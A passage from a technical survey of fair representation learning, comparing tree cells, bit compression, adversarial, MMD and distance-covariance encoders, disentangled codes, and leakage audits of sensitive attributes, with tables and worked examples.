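More cells preserve more detail, but each contains fewer people, so the counts are less certain. Smaller cells can also reveal more about group membership. Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of cells under several settings, two of which appear below. The first puts nearly all the weight on fairness and requires at least 1,000 people per cell. The second puts more weight on accuracy and allows cells with as few as ten people.

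| Maximum cells | Fair setting: accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate | Accurate setting: accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 77.4% | 0.008 | 0.072 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the accurate setting, going from 3 cells to 50 raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and reduced the measured gap, but it also more than doubled the certificate. A builder who looked only at the measured gap would choose 50 cells, while a regulator who wanted a guarantee against hostile users would have reason to prefer fewer.

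Using a finite set of categories doesn't make a representation fair. Jovanović and colleagues also tried k-means clustering, which groups similar people without regard to S, with between 2 and 500 clusters. They could still calculate certificates, but the certificates and the measured gaps were both much worse than with the fair trees. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) also learns a finite set of codes without a fairness term. It addresses fairness only when generating synthetic records, and the rate at which a model ranks a positive case above a negative one falls by about 15 percentage points.

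### Compression into bits

A category can also be a string of bits. The method in Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), *Fair Representations by Compression*, removes group information without ever penalising it directly. A neural network turns X into m numbers, which the method rounds to 0 or 1. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct X from these bits and S. Training minimises:

reconstruction error + β × H(Z)

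H(Z) is the entropy of the code, the average number of bits needed to store it after removing predictable patterns. A third network estimates this entropy by predicting each bit from the previous bits. The builder needs X and S for training but not outcomes, and a new applicant's code depends only on X.

The decoder already has S, so bits that merely repeat the group make the code longer without improving the reconstruction. Gitiaux and Rangwala express this as an identity between amounts of mutual information:

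I(Z, S) = I(Z, X) − I(X, {Z, S}) + I(X, S)

The left side is the information the code contains about the group. The terms on the right are the information the code contains about X, the information the code and the group together contain about X, and a constant that depends only on the data.

Suppose X consists of two facts of one bit each: a person's group, and whether their income is in the upper half of that group. A code that stores both facts contains 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 bit of information about the group, while one that stores only the income fact contains 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 bits. The decoder can reconstruct X equally well from either code, so training favours the shorter one.

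In real data, an address reveals something about a person even to somebody who already knows the person's group, so a lightly compressed code may keep that information, along with what the address reveals about the group. A larger β removes more of this information but also makes the reconstruction worse. The builder can't work out from the identity how unfair a particular trained code can be.

Gitiaux and Rangwala therefore measured leakage with auditors, networks trained to predict S from the finished code. They used Adult, COMPAS, Heritage Health and a set of simple images, and defined S by combining attributes, such as sex and race in Adult, which gave ten groups. Shorter codes generally made the auditors less accurate, although the results varied more on Adult and COMPAS, where the test sets had only 3,256 and 617 people. On all four datasets, compressing the data into bits worked at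 least as well as adding random noise to limit information.

In the Adult dataset, compression mixed the sexes much more than it mixed the income levels. A measure of how far women's codes were from those of the nearest men fell by 30 percent, while a similar measure for people with different incomes fell by 8 percent.

These codes come without a certificate. A 64-bit string has about 18 billion billion possible values, so in a dataset of 49,000 people, nearly everyone could have a different code, and counting how many people from each group share a code would be pointless. If compression left five bits, there would be only 32 possible codes, and the builder could calculate a certificate in the same way as for the cells of a tree.

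### Masking part of the code

With most methods, the builder has to train a new encoder for each compromise between fairness and detail. *SoFaiR* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2022) gives the example of a hospital, where this is inconvenient because the same data may be used to predict heart disease, for which sex is medically relevant, and whether patients will pay their bills, for which it shouldn't matter. SoFaiR's adjustable representation can serve both purposes with one trained model, by hiding more or fewer bits.

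The encoder describes each person by several numbers between 0 and 1, each stored in up to eight bits, with the most significant bits first. The builder sets β after training, and a higher β masks more bits at the end. For example, the number 0.7 becomes 10110011 in eight bits, or about 0.699. With β = 0.5, only the first five bits, 10110, remain, which gives 0.6875.

Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that this kind of compression can, in principle, find the best compromises. Let D be the permitted reconstruction error and R(D) the smallest number of bits that achieves it when the decoder knows S. The least information about S that any code can contain is:

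I(D) = R(D) + D − H(X | S)

H(X | S) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the group is known, and it doesn't depend on the code. The formula holds as long as each extra unit of permitted error saves at least one bit. Once it saves less than that, a code can avoid revealing anything about S. The theorem describes ideal encoders, which trained networks only approximate.

To test the approximation, they plotted the estimated information about S against the reconstruction error and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means less group information at the same reconstruction error.

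| Data and sensitive attribute | SoFaiR | Separate model for each β | SoFaiR with a decoder that lacks S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple images, orientation | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Adult, sex | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Adult, sex and race | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Heritage Health, sex and age | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

One model did slightly better than separate models on Adult and worse on the other two datasets. The results were worse on every dataset when the decoder lacked S (last column), which supports the theory. On the image data, 16 settings took about 8 hours with SoFaiR and 137 hours with separate models. The information estimates come from five auditing networks, so the true leakage may be higher.

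With SoFaiR, the builder can also see some of what compression removes. On Adult, the bits that differed most between groups tended to be at the end of the code, where the mask hides them first. As the builder tightened the protection of sex, the code first lost information about working hours, then about occupation and family relationship, and finally about marital status. A data user who needed working hours would have to ask for a longer code, which reveals more about sex.

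Nested codes also make it less dangerous for users to combine their features. If a bank has the first five bits and an insurer has all eight, the two together know little more than the insurer alone, apart from where the bank's mask begins.

### What a few categories leave out

Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) prove in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* that, for a single known yes-or-no task, two categories are enough to get the best possible accuracy under any limit on the parity gap. In effect, the categories are "approve" and "refuse".

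Other measures of performance, such as the quality of predicted probabilities, can require more categories. Kozdoba and colleagues prove that, in this more general case, the encoder needs only a person's group and chance of a positive outcome to produce the best representation. They also prove that no category has to combine more than one such chance from each group. For example, one category might contain people from group A with a 70 percent chance of repaying and people from group B with a 50 percent chance. Once the builder has sorted these chances into a finite number of levels, a finite set of categories can come as close as desired to the best representation of any kind.

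These results let them calculate the best compromise between accuracy and fairness without training an encoder. They first estimate each person's chance of a positive outcome and then solve an optimisation problem over the categories. On Heritage Health and two sets of census data, the calculated optimum matched or exceeded FARE and four neural methods at almost every level of fairness. No method can beat the true optimum, so the exceptions must come from errors in the estimates, an imperfect solution or chance in the test data. The calculation requires outcome data for the task, and so far it covers only two groups and mainly yes-or-no outcomes.

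Keeping so little information also makes these categories unsuitable for other tasks. In the earlier example with a bank and an insurer, 100 of the 200 people would repay, and 50 of those would make an insurance claim. Among the 100 who would default, 75 would make a claim. Suppose the builder releases only two categories, "would repay" and "would default". The bank can then make perfect decisions. The insurer can do no better than guess that everyone in the "would default" category will claim, and make either guess for the "would repay" category, which is evenly split. It is right about 125 people, the same number as if it had no data and guessed that all 200 would claim.

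More categories would help the insurer only if they separated people by something related to claims. A tree trained on repayment isn't optimized to make those distinctions, and data users can't tell apart two people in the same cell. Jovanović and colleagues name performance on new tasks as one of FARE's main weaknesses. A builder can reduce the problem by trying to reconstruct all of X, as the prototype and compression methods do, but a small set of categories can still describe people only roughly. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues hoped to replace prototypes with multidimensional representations, which they thought might work better for both the original task and new ones.

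## Continuous representations, and ones adjustable to several groups

Neural networks can supply the richer representations that Zemel and colleagues hoped for. A vector of fifty real numbers distinguishes people whom a set of ten prototypes would lump together. Researchers have developed three main ways to train a network so that the vector hides S: adversarial training, matching the groups' distributions, and penalising statistical dependence on S.

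Even when a representation is more detailed, most methods require the builder to decide before training which attribute to hide and how thoroughly. If one data user needs features that hide sex and another needs features that hide age, the builder has to train two encoders. Some later methods let the builder make these choices after training.

### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey proposed the adversarial design in 2016, and Madras and colleagues adapted it to different definitions of fairness. Their system has four parts:

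- the encoder turns X, and optionally S, into Z;
- the classifier predicts an outcome Y from Z;
- the decoder reconstructs X from Z and S;
- the adversary predicts S from Z.

The parts share one objective:

L = α × prediction loss + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversary's score

For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the sum of the shares it identifies correctly in each group, minus 1. No model that uses Z can have a parity gap larger than the best possible score. Training alternates between adjusting the encoder, classifier and decoder slightly to reduce L, with the adversary fixed, and adjusting the adversary slightly to raise its score, with the other three fixed. After training, the builder keeps only the encoder.

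The builder chooses the weights α, β and γ, and can set β to zero and drop the decoder if only one task matters, as Madras and colleagues did for predicting income on the Adult data. The reconstruction term is essential for features that others will reuse. Suppose the builder trains with repayment as Y, and the data include people's insurance claims, which don't help predict repayment but differ somewhat between the groups. Keeping the claims in Z would raise the adversary's score by 0.1 and reduce the reconstruction error by 0.3. With γ = 2 and β = 0, keeping them adds 0.2 to L, so training removes them and an insurer can no longer use the features. With β = 1, keeping them lowers L by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so they stay. In their experiments on reuse, Madras and colleagues set β to 1 and found that α = 0 worked better than keeping the classifier.

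Edwards and Storkey scored the adversary by cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. Because this loss averages over all people, the larger group counts more, which can make the encoder learn the wrong features. Suppose there are 900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, and the builder compares two encoders. Each puts some people in a special category and everyone else in a common one.

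| | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the special category | 180 from A (20%) | 15 from B (15%) |
| Largest possible parity gap | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Best adversary's cross-entropy | 0.439 bits | 0.418 bits |

A high cross-entropy means that the adversary performs badly, so training would favour encoder 1, even though encoder 1 allows the larger gap. If the groups were equal in size, the cross-entropies would be 0.892 bits for encoder 1 and 0.921 for encoder 2, and training would favour encoder 2. The score that Madras and colleagues use equals the largest possible gap for each encoder, whatever the groups' sizes.

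Madras and colleagues acknowledge that this score is harder to optimise. On the Adult data, the encoder trained for a given definition of fairness was usually the most accurate when the permitted unfairness was small. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attributed to the instability of adversarial training. In *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) add that the results are sensitive to the training settings, and that features that defeat one adversary may fail against a stronger one.

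### Matching the groups' distributions

A builder can avoid the adversary by measuring directly how far apart the two groups' features are and adding that distance to the objective. The variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues was an early example. An autoencoder is an encoder trained together with a decoder, and in the variational kind the encoder's output sets the centre and spread of a distribution from which the builder draws Z at random. Louizos and colleagues added a penalty called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares how similar people are within and across groups:

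MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

A common measure of similarity between features z and z′ is exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The builder chooses σ, which sets how quickly the similarity falls.

Suppose Z is a single number. Everyone in group A has the value 0, while half of group B has −1 and half has 1. Both groups average 0, so comparing averages would show no difference, yet a bank could approve everyone at 0 and refuse everyone else. With σ = 1, the average similarities are 1 within A, 0.568 within B and 0.607 between the groups. MMD² is therefore about 0.35, and training would push the groups together.

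Sinigaglia and colleagues use a different distance, based on the *characteristic function*. For each frequency t, this function gives the average of the wave e^(itZ) over everyone in a group. Two distributions are identical only if these averages agree at every frequency. The method draws frequencies at random and compares each group with a standard normal distribution instead of comparing the groups with each other. It needs S during training but not for new applicants. On German Credit, with gender as the sensitive attribute, it predicted the outcome with 74.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.0 percent for the variational fair autoencoder. The number of frequencies needed grows quickly with the length of Z, so the method works less well when Z is long.

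They also offer a version that needs less computation because it matches only each feature's mean and variance across groups. They prove that if the groups' means are equal, the best logistic regression for recovering S ignores the features, and they present this as a guarantee for users who train such models. But those models can still approve the groups at very different rates. Suppose a feature is −1 for half of group A and 1 for the other half, while in group B it is 0 for three quarters, −2 for an eighth and 2 for an eighth. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the penalty is zero and a logistic regression cannot recover the group. Yet a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 approves 50 percent of group A and 12.5 percent of group B. A logistic regression trained to predict repayment could easily produce that cut-off.

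### Penalising dependence

The third approach treats S and Z as two variables and penalises any statistical relationship between them. Ordinary covariance would miss the example in which group A has 0 and group B has −1 or 1, because it detects only linear relationships. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, use *distance covariance*, which measures whether people who differ more in S also tend to differ more in Z:

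DC(S, Z) = E[|S − S′| × ‖Z − Z′‖] − 2 × E[|S − S′| × ‖Z − Z″‖] + E|S − S′| × E‖Z − Z′‖

The letters without primes describe one randomly chosen person, and those with one and two primes describe two others. E is the average over all such choices. In the example, with groups of equal size coded as 0 and 1, the result is 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.125. Distance covariance is zero only if S and Z are independent, and it can be calculated from the distances between people in each batch of training data, without an adversary. Shi and colleagues minimise:

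prediction loss + λ × DC(S, Z) − μ × DC(Y, Z)

The last term rewards features that are related to the outcome.

They tested a version aimed at equalized odds, which measures the dependence separately among people with the same outcome. The table compares it with an unconstrained model and a version of Madras and colleagues' adversarial method. The score gap is based on the largest parity gap, in percentage points, that any cut-off on the model's score would produce.

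| Data, sensitive attribute | Accuracy: unconstrained | Adversary | Distance covariance | Score gap: unconstrained | Adversary | Distance covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 77.7% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 12.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Bank deposits, age | 90.7% | 88.8% | 90.6% | 11.3 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Occupations in biographies, gender | 79.8% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sentiment of messages, dialect | 71.2% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 39.9 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
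| Wavy hair in photographs, gender | 83.5% | 80.2% | 80.1% | 48.1 | 19.5 | 18.0 |

Distance covariance gave the smaller gap on four of the five tasks, but the adversary came close on most of them and did better on Adult. The higher accuracy on Adult is not good evidence that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy there, because the unconstrained model was right only 77.7 percent of the time, while Ding and colleagues got 85 percent from an ordinary logistic regression on the original Adult task.

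On the biographies, with the same settings, penalising the features left accuracy at 77.9 percent, while penalising only the model's predictions reduced it to 64.8 percent. But the penalty on predictions produced a smaller gap in true positive rates, 5.1 points against 9.0.

Shi and colleagues then discarded the trained classifier and fitted a new one to the same features and outcome, without a fairness penalty. The score gap rose only from 7.3 to 7.5 on Adult and from 18.0 to 19.5 on the photographs.

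They also prove a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores, but it depends on how sharply the data user's model responds to small changes in Z. Distance covariance and MMD share this weakness. If everyone in group A has the value 0.500 and everyone in group B has 0.501, both measures are almost zero, yet a bank that sets its cut-off between the two values can approve all of one group and none of the other. The statistical distance would be 1, which reveals the danger. A regulator who worries about hostile users should therefore not accept a small MMD or distance covariance as proof that the features are safe.

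### Age and other continuous attributes

Most methods assume that the sensitive attribute S divides people into a few groups. Age, income and weight are continuous, so builders usually sort their values into bins, which can hide large differences in scores within a bin. Suppose people in their twenties, thirties, forties and fifties are equally numerous, and a model gives them average scores of 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. If the builder compares only people under 40 with people 40 and over, both groups average 0.5 and the model looks fair.

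*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes using Expectation of Integral Probability Metrics* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) instead measures how far the average score at each value of S is from the overall average, and averages these differences over everyone. In the example, this gives 0.2. Its encoder applies the same idea to the features, using MMD to compare the distribution of Z at each age with its distribution in the whole population.

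With precise ages, the data may contain only one person of each age, which is too few to estimate a distribution. The method therefore also uses data from people of similar ages, giving more weight to those closer in age. If the builder sets the smoothing width to five years, someone of exactly the same age has a weight of 1, someone five years older or younger has 0.61, and someone ten years older or younger has 0.14. The builder then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

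Kong and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute, and on data from US communities, predicting crime with the Black share of the population as the sensitive attribute. It balanced fairness and accuracy better than three earlier methods that split the sensitive attribute into two bins. On Adult, those methods stopped becoming fairer beyond a certain point. Using more bins didn't close the gap either. An MMD method stopped improving at ten bins on Adult and at three on the crime data.

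The new method also beat two methods that penalise unfair predictions directly. This surprised Kong and colleagues, since a model that doesn't have to make its features fair should have more freedom to predict well. The direct methods fit the training data better, so overfitting probably explains their worse results on new data. On two datasets from a Slovak social network, the two approaches performed about equally. So far the new method handles only one continuous attribute at a time, and its guarantee covers mainly smooth models, as expected with MMD.

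### Features for one task or for many

Sinigaglia, Shi, Kong and their colleagues all trained their encoders to predict a particular outcome. Sinigaglia and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that high accuracy requires some specialisation. They distinguish specialised representations from general ones, which should serve many tasks, and reason that a builder can train another encoder for the next task if training takes few resources.

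That makes sense for a company that has all the data, but it gives up much of the separation between the duties of builders and data users. A credit bureau would need each bank's loan records and have to produce and check a new set of features for every customer. The bureau could replace the prediction term with a reconstruction term, as in the autoencoders, but the accuracy reported for specialised features would no longer apply.

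*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents FairTFM, a large network trained in advance to work with many different tables of data. It produces fair features for a new table without fitting an encoder to each task. The comparison included Zemel and colleagues' prototypes and a method that removes only linear correlation with S, both fitted separately to each task. FairTFM's trade-offs between fairness and accuracy were competitive when data users applied logistic regression and two kinds of tree-based model. The linear method worked best when the data user's model was also linear. If these results hold up, a builder could serve new customers with much less work, though it would still have to measure fairness in each population.

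### Dimensions that the builder can blank

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, train one encoder that can later hide any of several attributes. Instead of removing the sensitive information, the encoder collects it in marked places. Each person's code has a general part, z, and one marked number, b, for each sensitive attribute:

| z | b for sex | b for age |
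|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.4 |

To hide sex, the builder deletes the first marked number or replaces it with random noise. To hide age as well, it does the same to the number marked for age. With three marked attributes, the builder can produce eight versions of the features without retraining.

The training objective, which extends that of a variational autoencoder, has four parts:

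1. **Reconstruction.** A decoder must be able to rebuild X from the whole code.
2. **Prediction.** Each marked number must predict its own attribute. In the example, 2.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.89 that the person belongs to the group coded as 1.
3. **Separation.** The marked numbers must be independent of each other and of z. An adversary tries to tell real codes from shuffled ones, in which each part comes from a different person. If it can do no better than chance, the parts are independent.
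4. **Regularity.** The code must stay close to a simple standard distribution.

Because the separation term tests all the parts together, it also penalises features that carry information about the group only in combination, like the earlier income and rent columns.

Hiding several attributes jointly also protects the smaller groups formed by combining them, such as older women. Suppose a bank approves 70 percent of younger women and older men, but 30 percent of older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, approval rates match between the sexes and between the age groups, but the rates for younger and older women differ by 40 percentage points. If z is independent of sex and age jointly, a model that uses only z cannot create such a gap.

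The second and third aims conflict when the sensitive attributes are correlated. If race and language are correlated, for example, two numbers that predict them perfectly can't be independent. Training has to compromise between the two aims, so some information about race may remain after the builder blanks the number for race.

Creager and colleagues began with artificial images of white shapes on a black background, selected so that a shape's type was correlated with its horizontal position. The task was to predict position without relying on type. Blanking the number marked for type removed almost the whole parity gap with very little loss of accuracy. Two of the comparison methods separated the factors without using labels for the sensitive attributes, and another used the labels but had no separation term. For these methods, the researchers removed the number most correlated with type,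 which reduced the gap by at most about 0.05.

The method's results were weaker on real data. One task was to predict violent crime in 1,994 US neighbourhoods while hiding combinations of three related attributes: the Black share of the population, the income of Black residents and the share of people who spoke little English. The method was generally more accurate than the alternatives, but not for every combination. Another task was to predict heavy makeup in over 200,000 photographs of celebrities while hiding whether the person was male, chubby or wearing glasses. The method did well for many of the 15 groups tested, but for some it found no version with a small gap.

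In the photograph experiments, the encoder added random noise to each code z, and the data user's model trained on fresh noisy codes in each round. When Creager and colleagues removed the noise, accuracy rose but the parity gap became much worse. When they instead used one fixed noisy code per photograph, the model overfitted. A data user who receives many noisy codes for the same person can average out the noise and so approach the less fair version. Sending only one code per person is safer but makes the features less useful.

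### Separation without sensitive labels

To mark the dimensions, the builder must know S for the training data. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* whether an encoder could be fair without that knowledge if it kept different factors, such as an object's shape and colour, in different dimensions.

They assume that the outcome and the sensitive attribute are unrelated. Even then, accurate predictions can be unfair if the data mix the two. Let Y and S be separate coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and suppose the bank sees only their sum. If the sum is 0 or 2, the bank knows Y. If the sum is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average probability the bank assigns to Y = 1 is 0.25 for people with S = 0 and 0.75 for people with S = 1, although the two groups have the same outcomes. If the features contained Y and S as separate numbers,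 an accurate model would use Y and ignore S. No encoder could separate them given only the sum, because it doesn't contain enough information.

Locatello and colleagues examined 12,600 encoders trained without labels on seven sets of simple images. For each encoder, they trained models to predict one factor and used total variation to measure how much the predictions changed with another factor. The average change reached 15 to 25 percent on five of the seven datasets. Encoders that separated the factors better tended to be fairer, according to five of the six measures of separation. Better separation also went with higher accuracy, which may explain part of the relationship. Locatello and colleagues caution that a different selection of encoders could give different correlations.

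These results offer limited help to a credit bureau. An accurate model doesn't use a separate dimension for S only if S doesn't help predict the outcome. When two groups repay at different rates, S does help, so someone has to find that dimension and blank it. S also helped predict the outcome in Creager and colleagues' artificial images, where separation without labels barely reduced the gap.

### Requesting a limit

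A builder may also want to adjust how thoroughly the features hide S. With an objective like that of Madras and colleagues, the builder sets a weight, trains an encoder, measures the result and tries again. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that Song, Kalluri and colleagues published in 2019, in which the builder states a limit in advance:

maximise I(X, Z | S), subject to I(Z, S) < ε

The first quantity is the information that Z adds about a person whose group is already known, and the second is the information that Z contains about the group. Both are hard to calculate, so the method approximates them. It starts with a weight for each limit and raises that weight while the features exceed the limit. Once the features are within the limit, training focuses on keeping useful information. The earlier methods of Zemel et al., Edwards and Storkey, Madras et al., and Louizos et al. use versions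 of the same objective with fixed weights.

On the Adult data, the researchers limited three measures of unfairness to 0.1 each, corresponding to demographic parity, equalized odds and a weaker version of equalized odds. The new method met all three limits, with values of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.04. It scored 9.94 on the measure of useful information, compared with 9.34 for existing methods.

However, the limits apply to approximate amounts of information rather than to the parity gap, and the researchers call this a major limitation. A small amount of information can allow a large gap. If 72 percent of group A and 28 percent of group B are in one category and everyone else is in another, the categories contain only 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) of information about two equally large groups, but a bank could use them to create a gap of 0.44.

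Luo and colleagues' method limits the parity gap itself, at a confidence level the builder chooses, provided its adversary is the best possible. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the confidence level is 95 percent. In the test sample, the adversary classifies 54 percent of group A and 48 percent of group B as "A", a gap of 0.06. With 1,000 people in each group, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 0.104, so the encoder fails. With 5,000 in each, it is about 0.080, so the encoder passes. In tests on three datasets, each of six other methods either exceeded the limit in at least a tenth of cases or predicted less accurately than this method.

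### Who should control the adjustment

Creager and colleagues describe a practitioner who adapts the features to each task. If that practitioner is an untrusted data user, the arrangement defeats its purpose. The complete code is more dangerous than ordinary features because it contains a clearly labeled estimate of each person's sex, age or race, which a bank that wanted to discriminate could use without training a model to find it.

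The builder should therefore blank the dimensions before sharing anything. It should also encode new applicants itself instead of giving data users the encoder, since anyone who can run the whole encoder can produce the complete code. The data user can specify its task and the information it wants to keep, but the regulator should decide what the builder must hide for each task.

The same applies to limits and weights. Stanford AI Lab expects a data collector, a community organiser or a regulator to set the limit. A data user who cares only about accuracy would always ask for a looser limit.

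Even a builder who keeps control has to consider all the versions it has released. Suppose a bank receives features that hide sex but not age, and an insurer receives features for the same people that hide age but not sex. If the two firms match their records, they have the marked numbers for both sex and age. A single firm could get both by requesting features for two different tasks. The builder can prevent this by hiding from every user any attribute it must hide from one, but it then loses most of the benefit of an adjustable representation. Otherwise it has to rely on contracts that forbid users to combine versions, and somebody has to check that users comply.

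## How much sensitive information remains, and how the two forms compare

A builder who decides which version of the features to release still has to find out how much that version reveals. The usual test is an attack on the finished features:

1. The builder freezes the encoder and encodes a sample of people whose group it knows and whose data it did not use for training.
2. It trains new models on part of this sample to predict S from Z.
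3. It measures their accuracy on the rest of the sample and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

Madras and colleagues ran such a test on the Heritage Health data, where the sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over 70. Always guessing the larger group was right about 74 percent of the time. A new neural network was right 76.1 percent of the time using features from their adversarial encoder, and 78.4 to 78.7 percent of the time using features from four comparison encoders, none of which had been trained against an adversary that saw the features. Adversarial training therefore removed roughly half of the advantage over guessing. Part of the remaining advantage may be deliberate, because the encoder was trained for equalized odds, which allows the features to reveal whatever the outcome reveals about age.

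An accuracy of 76.1 percent is consistent with either a small or a large parity gap. If the network recognised everyone in the larger group, it must also have recognised about 8 percent of the smaller one, and a bank that used its guesses as decisions would create a gap of 0.08. The network would be equally accurate if it recognised everyone in the smaller group and 68 percent of the larger, but the gap would then be 0.68. A tester should therefore report the accuracy for each group separately.

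### Why a failed attack proves little

McNamara and colleagues' objection to testing with a single model also applies to these attacks. The adversary used in training is especially poor evidence because the encoder has learned to defeat that particular model. To measure how misleading it can be, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, used two artificial datasets. One contained points on two spiral sheets, one for each group, and the other contained simple images in which shape was the sensitive attribute. After training each encoder, they attacked its features with a new network and compared the result with the gap the builder had measured.

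| Data | Method | Gap the builder measured | Gap the new network produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | Adversary with cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Spirals | Adversary with group-balanced score | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Spirals | Added noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Images | Adversary with cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Images | Adversary with group-balanced score | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Images | Added noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

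The new network's first layers came from the decoder that the builder had trained to reconstruct X from Z, so the network could partly undo the encoding before predicting the group. A data user would not normally have this decoder, but could train a similar one with some examples of X.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also found that a classifier trained afterwards could recover attributes that adversarial training was supposed to suppress. It suggests two causes: an adversary with too little capacity, and attributes correlated with the outcome the features must predict.

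A stronger attacker helps, but no attacker can settle the question for every population if the encoder produces too many different codes. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove this with a population in which each code belongs entirely to one group, chosen by a coin toss. Anyone with the full list of codes could identify everybody's group, so the largest possible parity gap is 1. But a tester can only guess the group for codes that do not appear in the sample. With K equally common codes and a sample of n people, the chance that a new person has such a code is:

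(1 − 1/K)ⁿ

For a million codes and 10,000 people, this is 0.99, so on average the tester would find a gap of only about 0.01. With ten codes, the same sample would almost certainly contain all of them. Attacks on real populations often succeed because people with similar codes tend to have similar chances of belonging to a group. But a builder who wants a guarantee that holds for any population needs a small number of codes or some other restriction.

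Gitiaux and Rangwala propose adding random noise to the features, so that the codes of different people overlap. If r is the greatest length of any feature vector, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people sampled from each group, then on average the tester underestimates the largest gap by at most:

2 × exp(r² / 2σ²) × (1/√n_A + 1/√n_B)

With r = 1 and 10,000 people from each group, the limit is about 0.07 for σ = 1 and 0.30 for σ = 0.5. For σ = 0.25 it is 119, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. One experiment on the Adult data used σ = 0.015, so the formula would guarantee nothing unless the features lay in a similarly small range. In tests on Adult and Heritage Health, enough noise did keep the gaps of the new networks below the builder's measurement. Jovanović and colleagues object that a bound on the average guarantees nothing about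 the particular sample a builder has.

### Encoders that keep everything

Some encoders cannot hide anything, however long they train. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, prove that a deterministic network that gives different codes to any two different records removes no information about S:

I(Z, S) = I(X, S)

If each code belongs to exactly one record, anyone who knows the code could in principle look up the record, so Z is as informative as X and the largest possible parity gap is the same as for the raw data. A model with enough data and precision could still separate the two groups' codes, even though the network may move them so close together that this is difficult.

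The theorem applies to fewer networks than its wording suggests. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed curve to every number:

layer(x) = σ(Ax + b)

Here σ is the curve, not the noise level. Cerrato and colleagues state the condition only for the curve, which must never give two different inputs the same output. The S-shaped sigmoid and tanh curves meet this condition. But the proof treats the entire layer as one-to-one, so the weights must not map two different records to the same values either.

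Suppose X contains two columns, income in whole thousands of dollars and group, coded as 0 or 1. If the weights are 1 for income and 0 for group, two applicants from different groups who both earn $41,000 get the same value, 41, and the information in the group column is gone. If the weight for group is 0.001 instead, they get 41 and 41.001, and the third decimal place still identifies the group. Training changes weights in small steps, so it is much more likely to end with a tiny weight than with exactly zero.

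Cerrato and colleagues add that the result holds even if Z has fewer numbers than X. This is true for nearly all weights when the set of records is finite, because each record stays distinct. It is not true in general, because if every combination of values is possible, a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs must give some different inputs the same output.

A fair encoder has to give the right people from different groups the same representation. The income ranks described earlier do this. They are deterministic and can take any value between 0 and 1, yet they hide each person's group.

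Cerrato and colleagues list several kinds of network to which the theorem does not apply. One kind uses randomness, as variational autoencoders do. Another rounds coarsely, which computers do anyway when a sigmoid's output is so close to 1 that they store it as 1. A third uses hard clustering, which merges all records in the same cluster. Networks with the common ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero, also merge records, but with discrete data the information in Z then changes only in jumps, so it is hard to reduce by small adjustments.

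Features that escape the theorem can still be unfair. If incomes are in whole thousands and the noise never exceeds 100, rounding to the nearest thousand recovers every income. A single bit can record a person's sex. As noted earlier, a data user can also reduce the noise by averaging several copies. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to the features of an image model, tests attackers that average 5 or 50 copies and notes that this makes the sensitive attribute easier to recover. Averaging 50 independent copies cuts the noise's standard deviation to about a seventh.

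### Eight methods under attack

Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets to see how much the theorem matters in practice. The sensitive attribute was ethnicity in COMPAS, gender in Adult and German Credit, age in bank marketing records, and race in the Alaska and Hawaii census datasets. The researchers chose these two states because flexible models predicted race from the raw data there much better than linear models did, so a weak attacker would probably miss much of the information about race.

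For each combination of method and dataset, they made 15 random splits, with two thirds of the people for training and one third for testing. In each split they tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that best predicted the outcome. They then retrained the model with each of 11 weights on fairness, from 0 to 1, and took the output of its second-to-last layer as Z. The attacker was an automated search over ways of preparing the data, types of model and settings. In total they fitted about 225,000 models and ran 110,000 automated fits, which took four computers about a week.

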